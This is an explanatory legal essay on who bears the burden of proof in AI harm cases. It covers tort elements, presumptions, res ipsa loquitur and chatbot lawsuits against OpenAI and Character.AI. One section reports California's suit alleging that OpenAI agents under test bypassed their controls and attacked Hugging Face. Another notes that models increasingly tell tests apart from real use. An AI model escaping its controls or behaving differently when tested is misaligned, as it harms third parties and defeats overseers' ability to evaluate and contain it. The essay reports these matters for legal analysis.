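# Who should bear the burden of proof for claims that an AI system is safe

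## What a burden of proof is and where AI safety claims meet one

In law, the burden of proof is one side's duty to prove a disputed fact. It matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, because the court still has to decide and the party with the burden loses. Regulators apply a similar rule. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show regulators that it is safe and effective, and regulators do not have to show that it is dangerous.

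Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the question in both places. People who believe that a chatbot hurt them or a relative are suing the companies behind it, and lawmakers disagree about whether a company should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes those suits as coordinated. The claimant, or party that sues (Americans say plaintiff), can therefore be a person, a company or a state. The other party is the developer, which builds the AI system, or the deployer, which uses it or offers it to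 others. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a hospital that runs a triage assistant on someone else's model is only a deployer.

### The burdens, in one invented case

Anna, who takes a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back pain. Its answer is yes, which is wrong because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Ten days later a hospital treats her for stomach bleeding, and she sues the chatbot's developer.

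The court has the saved conversation, a pharmacy receipt for the tablets and the hospital's records. Anna's doctor blames the tablets, while the developer's expert blames an old ulcer. A former employee remembers warning a manager, before release, that the model got drug interactions wrong, but the manager denies it. Neither side has offered evidence on whether a safer design was feasible at the time. What follows applies different rules to this same evidence.

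Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties, which is why the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) quotes a treatise that ranks it among the "slipperiest" of legal terms. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be decided at all. Section 110 of the California Evidence Code (2025) defines it as the duty to introduce evidence "sufficient to avoid a ruling against him on the issue". The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains that the trial judge decides whether this duty has been met by looking for a rational basis on which a jury could find the fact, which is a fairly low bar. In Anna's case, the burden matters for the question of a safer design. If she has to produce evidence of one and doesn't, she loses any part of the claim that depends on it, and the jury never considers the point. If the developer has to produce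 evidence that no safer design was feasible and doesn't, the developer loses the point instead.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. The party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the jurors find Anna's doctor and the developer's expert equally convincing. Anna wins on causation if the developer bears the burden, but loses if she bears it, since, in the words of a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, "Evenly balanced evidence is not sufficient."

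Something close to this happened in *Schaffer*. An administrative judge put the burden on the boy's parents, called the evidence close and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. A federal appeals court then put the burden back on the parents, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The Court also remarked that very few cases end in a true tie, so the burden of persuasion alone probably decides fewer suits than one would expect from how much people argue over it. It may have more effect on which suits people bring, because a lawyer who expects to lose every tie has to spend more on experts or turn the client away.

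A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, defines as "more probably true than not true". Some issues require clear and convincing evidence, which must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable", according to the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*. If the jurors think there is about a 70% chance that the former employee really gave the warning, Anna has proved it on the ordinary standard. She has probably failed on the stricter one, because although courts attach no official number to "highly probable", 70% is hard to call a firm belief. The difference matters in California, where a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice,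 oppression or fraud to win punitive damages. The employee's testimony could therefore help Anna win compensation without being strong enough to win her punitive damages.

Legislatures that want to help one side often leave these rules alone and create a rebuttable presumption, which is a fact the court takes as true once one party shows certain other facts, unless the opponent disproves it. A statute might, for example, have courts presume that a chatbot's advice caused an injury once the claimant shows that the advice was dangerous and that she followed it. Anna can show both, so she establishes causation if the developer offers no evidence against it. But the developer has its ulcer expert, and the effect of the expert's testimony depends on the kind of presumption the legislature wrote.

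Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), a presumption requires the opponent to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. The expert's testimony meets that requirement, so the presumption drops away, the jurors are back at their tie, and Anna loses. The California Evidence Code (2009) includes this kind of presumption, but also a stronger kind that serves a public policy beyond settling the dispute at hand and shifts the burden of proof itself. The developer must then persuade the jury that the advice did not cause the bleed, so Anna wins if there is a tie. A bill that creates "a rebuttable presumption" against AI developers can therefore help claimants a lot or only a little, depending on which burden it shifts.

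### What an injured person has to prove

Anna's suit is a tort claim, a civil claim for harm that does not depend on a contract between the parties. By default, American law requires her to prove all four elements of the standard claim: the developer owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered damage that a court can compensate. *Schaffer* describes decisions that put the whole burden on the opponent from the outset as "extremely rare", though courts do move it for particular elements. A defendant must also prove its own defences. If the developer argues that Anna ignored a clear warning on the screen, the developer has to prove it. Because burdens attach to single facts, one lawsuit can place some on the claimant and others on the defendant.

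The breach element depends on the type of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a duty to take such care to people they foreseeably put at risk, and that courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Under negligence, Anna has to show what the developer should have done differently, and the employee's warning helps her do that.

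Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care was taken. The old examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a town. Under strict liability, Anna would no longer have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove causation and damage, so the problem of the ulcer would remain. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that courts could treat developing the most powerful AI systems as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, though they note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of such activities.

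A design defect is a fault in a product's design rather than in one copy of it. If the chatbot's design makes confident wrong answers about drug interactions likely, every user gets the same defect. Under one common test, a design is defective if the product does not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who sued over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, argue that ChatGPT failed this test. Another common test compares the design's risks with its benefits, often against a safer alternative. American lawyers usually treat design defect as a matter of strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture, stricter in some states and closer to negligence in others. Claimants therefore cover both possibilities.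 Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design defect twice, once as strict liability and once as negligence.

Courts have not yet really tested any of this on a chatbot. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let design-defect claims go forward without deciding whether a chatbot is a "product", and the parties then settled. The San Francisco suits were still at an early stage in November 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

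General causation is whether something can cause a particular kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. Anna can easily show general causation, since pharmacologists know that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners. Specific causation is harder for her to show, because the ulcer might have bled anyway, or she might have taken the tablets whatever the chatbot had answered.

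In the closest real case, Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a disorder of the nervous system, drew up a recovery plan and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His physicians attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice, according to *AI in Health Care* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Lying still for long periods is an undisputed cause of clots, so an argument about causation in *Winters* would probably be about how much he lay still, and why.

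Many of the coordinated suits, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, are harder because the parties also dispute the general question of whether conversations with a chatbot can cause such a crisis in someone who would not otherwise have had one. Researchers would normally answer that question by comparing how often the harm occurs among users and non-users. Some victims will not have any evidence to meet a burden of production. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login a thief steals with an AI system's help. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

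### Before release and after harm

A court acts after somebody is hurt and decides who pays for that injury. A regulator with power over release decides whether the public gets a system, and on what conditions, when it may not have hurt anyone yet. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the strongest version as a licensing regime, under which companies must seek permission before they develop or deploy certain systems. The United States has no such regime for general-purpose chatbots. ArentFox Schiff reports that a Food and Drug Administration advisory committee is considering whether mental health tools built on generative AI need review before they go on the market, which is the nearest thing in the medical field.

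The burden of proof can decide the outcome here, as it did for Anna. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding would block a release if the developer had to prove safety, but not if an authority had to prove danger. The companies made the decision themselves and released the models with extra safeguards.

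Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. A burden of proof is one way to decide in advance which of those risks to take. It does not improve the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes it more difficult for developers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

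Passing such a review would not rule out liability in court, because judges typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding it. They have good reason to, since whether a chatbot is safe across all its users, most of them in the future, is a separate question from whether its answer made one woman, Anna, bleed over ten days. A chatbot that handles drug questions better than most pharmacists will still, over enough conversations, give somebody a wrong answer that injures them. And a chatbot so error-prone that no regulator should have allowed it may have had nothing to do with Anna's ulcer.

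Different people also hold the evidence for the two claims. The developer ran the tests and can run more, while Anna knows what she read, what she swallowed and how her stomach felt the month before. The parents in *Schaffer* relied on an old principle of fairness, that a litigant should not have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, largely because the statute gave parents access to the school's records and to an independent evaluation. In Anna's case the principle, taken at face value, would require the developer to prove that the design was safe and Anna to prove what she did with the answer. Dividing the burden this way is consistent even within a single suit, because a design-defect claim involves both the safety of the system and the cause of the injury.

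Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Schaffer*, thought it common ground that no single principle allocates the burden in every case. For AI, there are four competing views. The most traditional is that the injured person should prove every element, as in any other tort suit. The second would keep the lawsuit but shift the burden on defect or causation to the developer, at least once the claimant has shown certain basic facts. The third would require developers to show that a system is safe and get approval before releasing it. The fourth and most far-reaching would make developers pay for harm without proof of fault, and in some versions without proof that their system caused any particular person's injury.

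## The view that the injured person should prove the case

On the traditional view, Anna should get money from the developer only if she persuades the jury. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she should be left paying for her own stomach bleed. Defenders of this view think that anyone who asks a court to take money from a company, by force if the company refuses, should justify it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the Supreme Court, gave a more practical reason in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that courts are expensive to run and that moving a loss does no good in itself, so a loss should stay where it fell unless somebody shows a clear benefit in moving it, which evenly balanced evidence does not do.

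Defenders also point out that a negative is hard to prove. Under the opposite rule, the developer would have to prove that the chatbot's answer did not cause the bleeding, perhaps by showing that Anna would have taken the tablets whatever she read. In a suicide case, the developer would have to explain the death of somebody it never met. The argument is much weaker when the question is whether the design was safe, since the developer ran the tests.

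Presuming causation could also lead to many weak suits. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. If a third of them had used a chatbot, about 16,000 deaths a year would follow chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect. Few people want courts to presume causation from use alone, but the easier a presumption is to trigger, the more of these coincidental deaths it would cover.

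Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks American courts already reward too many doubtful claims. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the first of two essays in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2025, he describes the case of Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. Ball writes that there is almost no evidence that so little exposure causes cancer, yet a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, later reduced to $21 million. Ball counts 154,000 other Roundup suits. He adds that lawyers pursue the richest plausible defendant rather than the guiltiest, and he likens the result to a casino in which a few claimants win large sums and most get nothing.

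Ball's example is weaker than he suggests. He lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that consider Roundup's active ingredient an unlikely carcinogen, but its own cancer agency classified the ingredient in 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans. Johnson also won even though he bore the burden of proof. That may be a reason not to lighten the burden further, but it suggests that the ordinary rule protects defendants less than its supporters hope.

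Ball argues mainly against strict liability, and his preferred replacement is contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating, for each commercial customer, who pays for which foreseeable harm. The AI company might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and companies that took part would receive protection from tort claims.

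This suits businesses better than it suits Anna, who clicked through terms she could not change. Ball concedes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software contracts. The problem is harder for people injured by a careless developer they never dealt with because, as a reader commented under the essay, they have no contract at all. Ball's contracts could set aside money for these bystanders, who would have no say in the amount.

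Some legal scholars defend negligence for other reasons. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants courts to examine what developers did, and doubts that strict liability helps when developers don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, because it then only penalizes them. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence takes better account of benefits that reach people other than the developer. If a free chatbot gives thousands of people correct answers about their medicines, a jury deciding whether its developer was careless can count that in the developer's favour.

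### What a claimant has to prove against a developer

Duty is usually easy to prove in a negligence suit, and Choi notes that defendants seldom dispute it. They are more likely to dispute it when a user hurts someone else, because people ordinarily have no legal duty to stop third parties from doing harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

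To prove breach, Anna has to show what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. The test is the same for everybody, so even an unpaid hobbyist can't plead ignorance of a common technique. But nobody has to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. Anna could argue that a prudent developer would have tested its model on well-known drug interactions and fixed the errors. The former employee's testimony suggests that this developer knew about the errors and released the model anyway.

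She must then show that she would not have bled if the developer had been careful. Showing that she would not have bled without the chatbot is not enough, because a careful developer's model might have made the same mistake. She also has to prove proximate cause, meaning that the injury was foreseeable and not too remote. Choi thinks a developer has a decent argument on this point when other people have retrained its model and changed how it behaves. He thinks the argument that the model itself is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation is much weaker, since a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls can foresee the general kind of harm.

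The injury also has to be one that courts compensate, such as a stomach bleed. Courts often don't compensate emotional distress without physical harm, although they have loosened this rule, and they usually don't compensate lost profits alone.

Proving every element is easier than it sounds, because jurors usually consider the elements one at a time. Suppose they think that breach, factual cause and proximate cause are each 70% likely, and that the three are independent. Anna wins if they take each element separately, even though the chance that all three hold is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

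A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than its makers' conduct. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) considers this one of the most promising approaches to AI harms. Choi worries that this approach lets companies release a system and then disown what happens to it. In practice, claims about products and claims about conduct have become more alike, and Ball had to correct his first essay on this point. Courts applied strict liability to design defects for decades, but in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, recommended a risk-utility test. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

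Anna would first object that the model answers drug questions from memory. She would propose an alternative that the developer could have built at the time, such as a model that checks a database of drug interactions before it answers. Suppose that each year the check would have cost $3 million and prevented 50 bleeds, with an average loss of $100,000 per bleed. It would have prevented $5 million in losses, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. But if the check also made the chatbot refuse so many harmless questions that users lost $4 million worth of useful answers, its total cost would be $7 million and the original design would be reasonable.

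Anna would still have to show that the alternative would probably have prevented her own injury. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so her expert would have to ask it many times. If the original model approved the ibuprofen in 8% of runs and the alternative in 1%, the alternative would have prevented about seven in eight of the wrong answers, well above the 50% needed to meet the "more likely than not" standard. Anna has no such evidence, so she loses on this test wherever she bears the burden. In California, where many of the chatbot suits are, courts put part of that burden on the manufacturer.

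### Voluntary standards as evidence of care

Voluntary standards give jurors a firmer basis for judging care than two lawyers' opinions. If a published standard calls for testing medical answers and the developer skipped the tests, Anna has good evidence of carelessness. If the developer met the standard, Choi writes, it has persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof, because a whole industry can take too few precautions. Another reader of Ball's essay described this happening to American carmakers, who follow international software safety standards and still get sued in the United States.

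Choi found the early AI standards too vague to settle much. His example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer gains little by following such a document, and a claimant will struggle to prove that anyone breached it.

He suggests borrowing the test that courts use for doctors, who are not liable if they follow an established custom of practice, even one that only a minority follows. Developers could then disagree about methods without breaking the law, and their experts would have to tell a court what the custom is. Anna would have a harder case, because she could no longer argue that the whole industry should have done better.

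Ball would go further. One of his compromises would in effect give companies a safe harbour if they meet recognised best practices, so evidence of care would defeat the claim entirely. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, a 2026 proposal that OpenAI backed and its rival Anthropic opposed, would protect developers on easier terms. It covers disasters in which an advanced model contributes to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

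Under the ordinary rule, the victims of such a disaster could win by proving negligence. Under the bill, they would have to prove recklessness, which generally means that somebody at the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. They would have to meet a higher standard than Anna, who would still need to prove only negligence. OpenAI presented the bill as a way to reduce serious risks and keep useful technology available, but Anthropic objected to giving companies immunity in exchange for transparency.

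The usual arguments for making the injured person prove the case don't support this bill. They explain why a claimant should have to prove carelessness, but not why she should lose after proving it. Disasters on this scale are also too rare to produce many weak suits. A better argument is that a single verdict could bankrupt a developer, but that concerns the size of the damages rather than the burden of proof.

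### The chatbot suits so far

Most of what is publicly known about these suits comes from one side's allegations. In the main rulings so far, judges have decided which claims may go ahead, and they can allow a claim without deciding whether it is true.

The most detailed ruling came in May 2025 from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at fourteen. She alleged that he had become addicted to role-playing chatbots on the Character.AI app, which presented themselves as real people, and that he fatally injured himself moments after exchanging messages with one. The judge took her allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, and asked whether they made a plausible claim. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the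 judge was not prepared to accept that yet. The judge also allowed claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying the underlying technology and knowing it was dangerous.

The court went further on whether the app was a product than Mondaq's account suggests. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order, which treats the app as a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions in it. A California state court, however, held that social media platforms were not products, though it let the negligence claims against them continue.

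Garcia never had to prove causation. Doing so might have been difficult, because by her own account her son's therapist, who did not know about the chatbot, had blamed social media for his problems. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had predicted that the 2025 ruling would bring more suits and warned that such early wins might give claimants false hope.

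OpenAI's defence in *Raine v. OpenAI* centres on causation. Adam Raine's parents claim negligence and strict liability, for both defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Neither side's claims have been tested. If the jurors can't decide whether Raine would have died anyway, the ordinary rule favours OpenAI, but the company usually has to prove a defence of misuse.

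Some of the other families are trying to make breach easier to prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to coordinate the San Francisco suits, which discussed eight cases, including *Raine*. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of the eight, the claimants rely on negligence per se, which treats breaking certain laws as carelessness in itself. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If the argument succeeds, they won't have to show what a prudent developer would have done, but they will have to show that the company deliberately encouraged suicide, even though its chatbot generated the words.

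In a suit against OpenAI from October 2026, the lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that Mathias Habib, who died at fifteen, had no history of mental health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is true, OpenAI cannot dispute causation by pointing to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did in *Raine*. The family would still need evidence that the conversations caused his death, because a death can have causes that nobody discovers.

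Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim in which physical causation should be simpler. The parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can bring on seizures, so the argument would be about whether she followed the schedule and whether it killed her.

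One claimant has already won some protection without proving her case. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges negligence and design defect, among other claims, and says a former boyfriend who used ChatGPT is a danger to her. A judge kept his account blocked and told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued. The order was temporary, and the judge has not found OpenAI liable.

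### When the claimant is a state

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days in July. Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares.

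In the California Attorney General's Office statement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state still carries the burden of proof, but unlike Anna, it doesn't have to show that OpenAI injured a particular Californian. The immediate cause of the attack is also hardly in dispute, since OpenAI acknowledged in August that models under test had bypassed their controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

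The parties are more likely to fight over what OpenAI should have expected and what it told the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, that would be an argument from custom, which has the weakness that Choi describes. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

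California also had an advantage over private claimants, because Bonta's office could serve an investigative subpoena before it sued. The penalties are harder to predict. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each undisclosed incident once, the total would start at about $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every misled user, it could reach billions. Bonta also wants orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties.

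### Harms that nobody can prove

The main objection to the ordinary rule is that many people with a good claim can't prove it. Some never learn that an AI system was involved. Others have losses too small to justify a suit. Anna, for example, could easily spend more on the expert who reruns the model than she spent at the hospital. Even claimants with unlimited money can fail. Suppose a chatbot's advice causes 20 of every 100 stomach bleeds among its users on blood thinners, and nothing distinguishes those 20 from the rest. Each of the 100 can show only a 20% chance that the chatbot caused the bleed, so they would all lose if they sued, and the developer would pay nothing for the 20 injuries it caused.

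Defenders reply that reversing the burden would not fix this. If all 100 won because the developer could not disprove causation in any single case, the developer would pay for 80 injuries it did not cause. Choi describes negligence as a limited remedy that courts never meant to cover all social harms, and notes that legislatures can set up separate funds to compensate people without proof of fault. Ball accepts that the threat of lawsuits alone does little to make companies careful when the risk is a catastrophe, and for those cases he suggests collective insurance like that of the nuclear power industry. States can also sue on the public's behalf.

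That is a fair answer to the demand that all 100 should win. It does less for the 20 people the chatbot injured, because a compensation fund helps them only if a legislature creates one, and a state can sue only if somebody notices the harm. OpenAI itself announced the attack on Hugging Face, but a prosecutor might never notice 20 extra stomach bleeds spread over many hospitals.

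## The view that the burden should shift: American product liability

On one view, people who can't prove their case should have to prove less. Anna would have to establish a limited set of facts, and the developer would then have to answer them or lose. American courts have long done this in cases about falling objects, surgery and machinery. Their rules differ in what the claimant must show first and in whether the burden of production or the burden of persuasion then shifts, and either difference can decide Anna's case.

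### Accidents that suggest carelessness

The oldest rule is res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863. A barrel of flour had fallen from a window above a Liverpool shop and knocked down a passer-by named Byrne. No witness could say why it fell, and the trial judge dismissed the suit because there was no evidence of negligence. Pollock, one of the appeal judges, called it "preposterous" to make Byrne find witnesses from the warehouse, because a barrel could not roll out of one without some negligence, and said the shopkeeper had to prove any innocent explanation.

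Read literally, that puts the burden of persuasion on the shopkeeper. Modern American courts usually don't go that far. Under section 646 of the California Evidence Code, res ipsa loquitur is the weaker kind of presumption, which shifts only the burden of production. The jury may still infer carelessness from the accident after the presumption no longer applies.

The rule traditionally applies only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control over its cause, and the claimant did not contribute to it. Joseph Ybarra could not meet the control condition. He went into hospital in 1939 to have his appendix removed and woke with a pain in his right shoulder that developed into paralysis. Several doctors and nurses with different employers had handled him while he was unconscious. Gibson (1944), in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, held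 that everyone who had any control over his body or the instruments bore a "burden of initial explanation". When the case went back for trial, the staff lost even though they testified that they had seen nothing go wrong.

Control over an AI system is also divided. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces each output to choices by different people. The developer sets the training goal and selects the data, the deployer writes instructions and chooses the audience, and the user types the prompt. If a hospital's triage assistant gives a patient dangerous advice, *Ybarra* offers a reason to make both the hospital and the model's developer explain themselves. But this patient is awake and typed the question, and users can coax a model into a bad answer. Gibson limited the ruling to people injured while unconscious during medical treatment, so a court would have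 to extend it to cover this case.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks control is the wrong test for these models because it does little to identify cases that suggest the developer was careless. He prefers a newer wording of the rule, which covers accidents that ordinarily result from the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant.

Under that wording, a lot depends on how often careful developers' models make the same mistake. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and careless developers' models approve a dangerous drug combination in 8% of conversations, compared with 1% for careful developers' models. In 1,000 conversations spread evenly across developers, the careless developers' models would give 8 wrong answers (100 × 8%) and the careful developers' models would give 9 (900 × 1%). Only 47% of the wrong answers would then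 come from careless developers' models.

Now suppose that careless developers' models encourage suicide in 1% of conversations with suicidal users, and careful developers' models in 0.01%. Out of 100,000 such conversations, the careless developers would account for 100 cases and the careful ones for 9, so 92% of the cases would come from careless developers. These numbers are invented, but they show why a grossly abnormal output is much better evidence of negligence than an ordinary mistake like the one Anna received.

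### Products that malfunction

The malfunction doctrine applies the same idea to products. A claimant normally has to identify a specific defect. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of this law, lets a jury infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and did not result solely from other causes. This inference helps claimants meet the burden of production on defect, but they still have to persuade the jury and prove proximate cause and damage in the usual way.

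A federal appeals court read the doctrine narrowly in August 2026. Millentine Coates said the airbags in her fourteen-year-old Ford Explorer went off for no reason on a clear road, causing her to crash into a hillside. The airbag control module recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, reasoned that the doctrine exists for people who can't examine the product, typically because the accident destroyed it, and that Coates could have examined hers. Porter also found her evidence too weak, since the car had had three owners, several repairs and more than 93,000 miles of use, any of which, rather than Ford, might have caused a fault. Porter acknowledged that courts disagree about whether claimants can use the doctrine when the product survives.

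This reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. Anna can still type her question into it, but she can't inspect the model, and the developer may have replaced the version that answered her. If the developer deleted that version, she has a good argument that the product is gone. If the developer kept it and a court gives her expert access, *Coates* suggests that she has to use that access. The car's age and repairs have no real equivalent, because the model doesn't wear out and stays under the developer's control until it answers. If a model can be downloaded and retrained by anyone, its developer could argue, as Ford did, that somebody else introduced the fault.

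It is also unclear what counts as a malfunction when a model's answers vary from run to run. An airbag that opens on a clear road has plainly failed. But a chatbot that gets the ibuprofen question right 92 times in 100 is arguably working as designed even on the other eight, because its developer built it to choose among likely answers. Hilbert compares such a model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chooses the die but not any particular roll. If courts accept the comparison, one bad answer won't show a defect. Anna would still have to pay the expert who reruns the model, so the doctrine would have saved her very little.

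Robots have raised doubts about the doctrine too. Beglinger (2019), in *A Broken Theory*, argued that surgical robotics needed a new one.

Even where the doctrine applies, defendants can often defeat it. The New York Court of Appeals requires a claimant who can't identify a flaw to rule out every cause of the failure not attributable to the defendant, and it dismissed a suit under that rule in 2008. A 2018 New York state court decision applied a rule that gives the claimant this task once the defendant offers "any evidence" that the accident was not necessarily due to a defect. An AI developer could point to an oddly worded prompt or to instructions a deployer had added.

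### Designs that the manufacturer must justify

California shifts more of the burden to the manufacturer. In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on sloping ground at a building site. When the load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump. He did, and falling lumber hit him. His experts testified that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts answered that Barker had used the loader on ground it was not meant for, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury sided with the manufacturer, ten to two.

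The state's supreme court reversed because the jury instructions were wrong. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, set out two ways to prove a design defect. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is to show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

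Tobriner said explicitly that the burden of persuasion shifts to the defendant, and one reason he gave was that such matters are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The parents in *Schaffer* made the same argument and lost. But they had a statutory right to see the school's records, whereas Barker had only the information his lawyers could obtain from the manufacturer after he sued.

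If there is no evidence on whether a safer design was feasible, Anna loses that point under the Restatement's test, but the developer loses it under *Barker*. She loses the suit under either test, because she has to prove causation and the evidence on it is evenly balanced.

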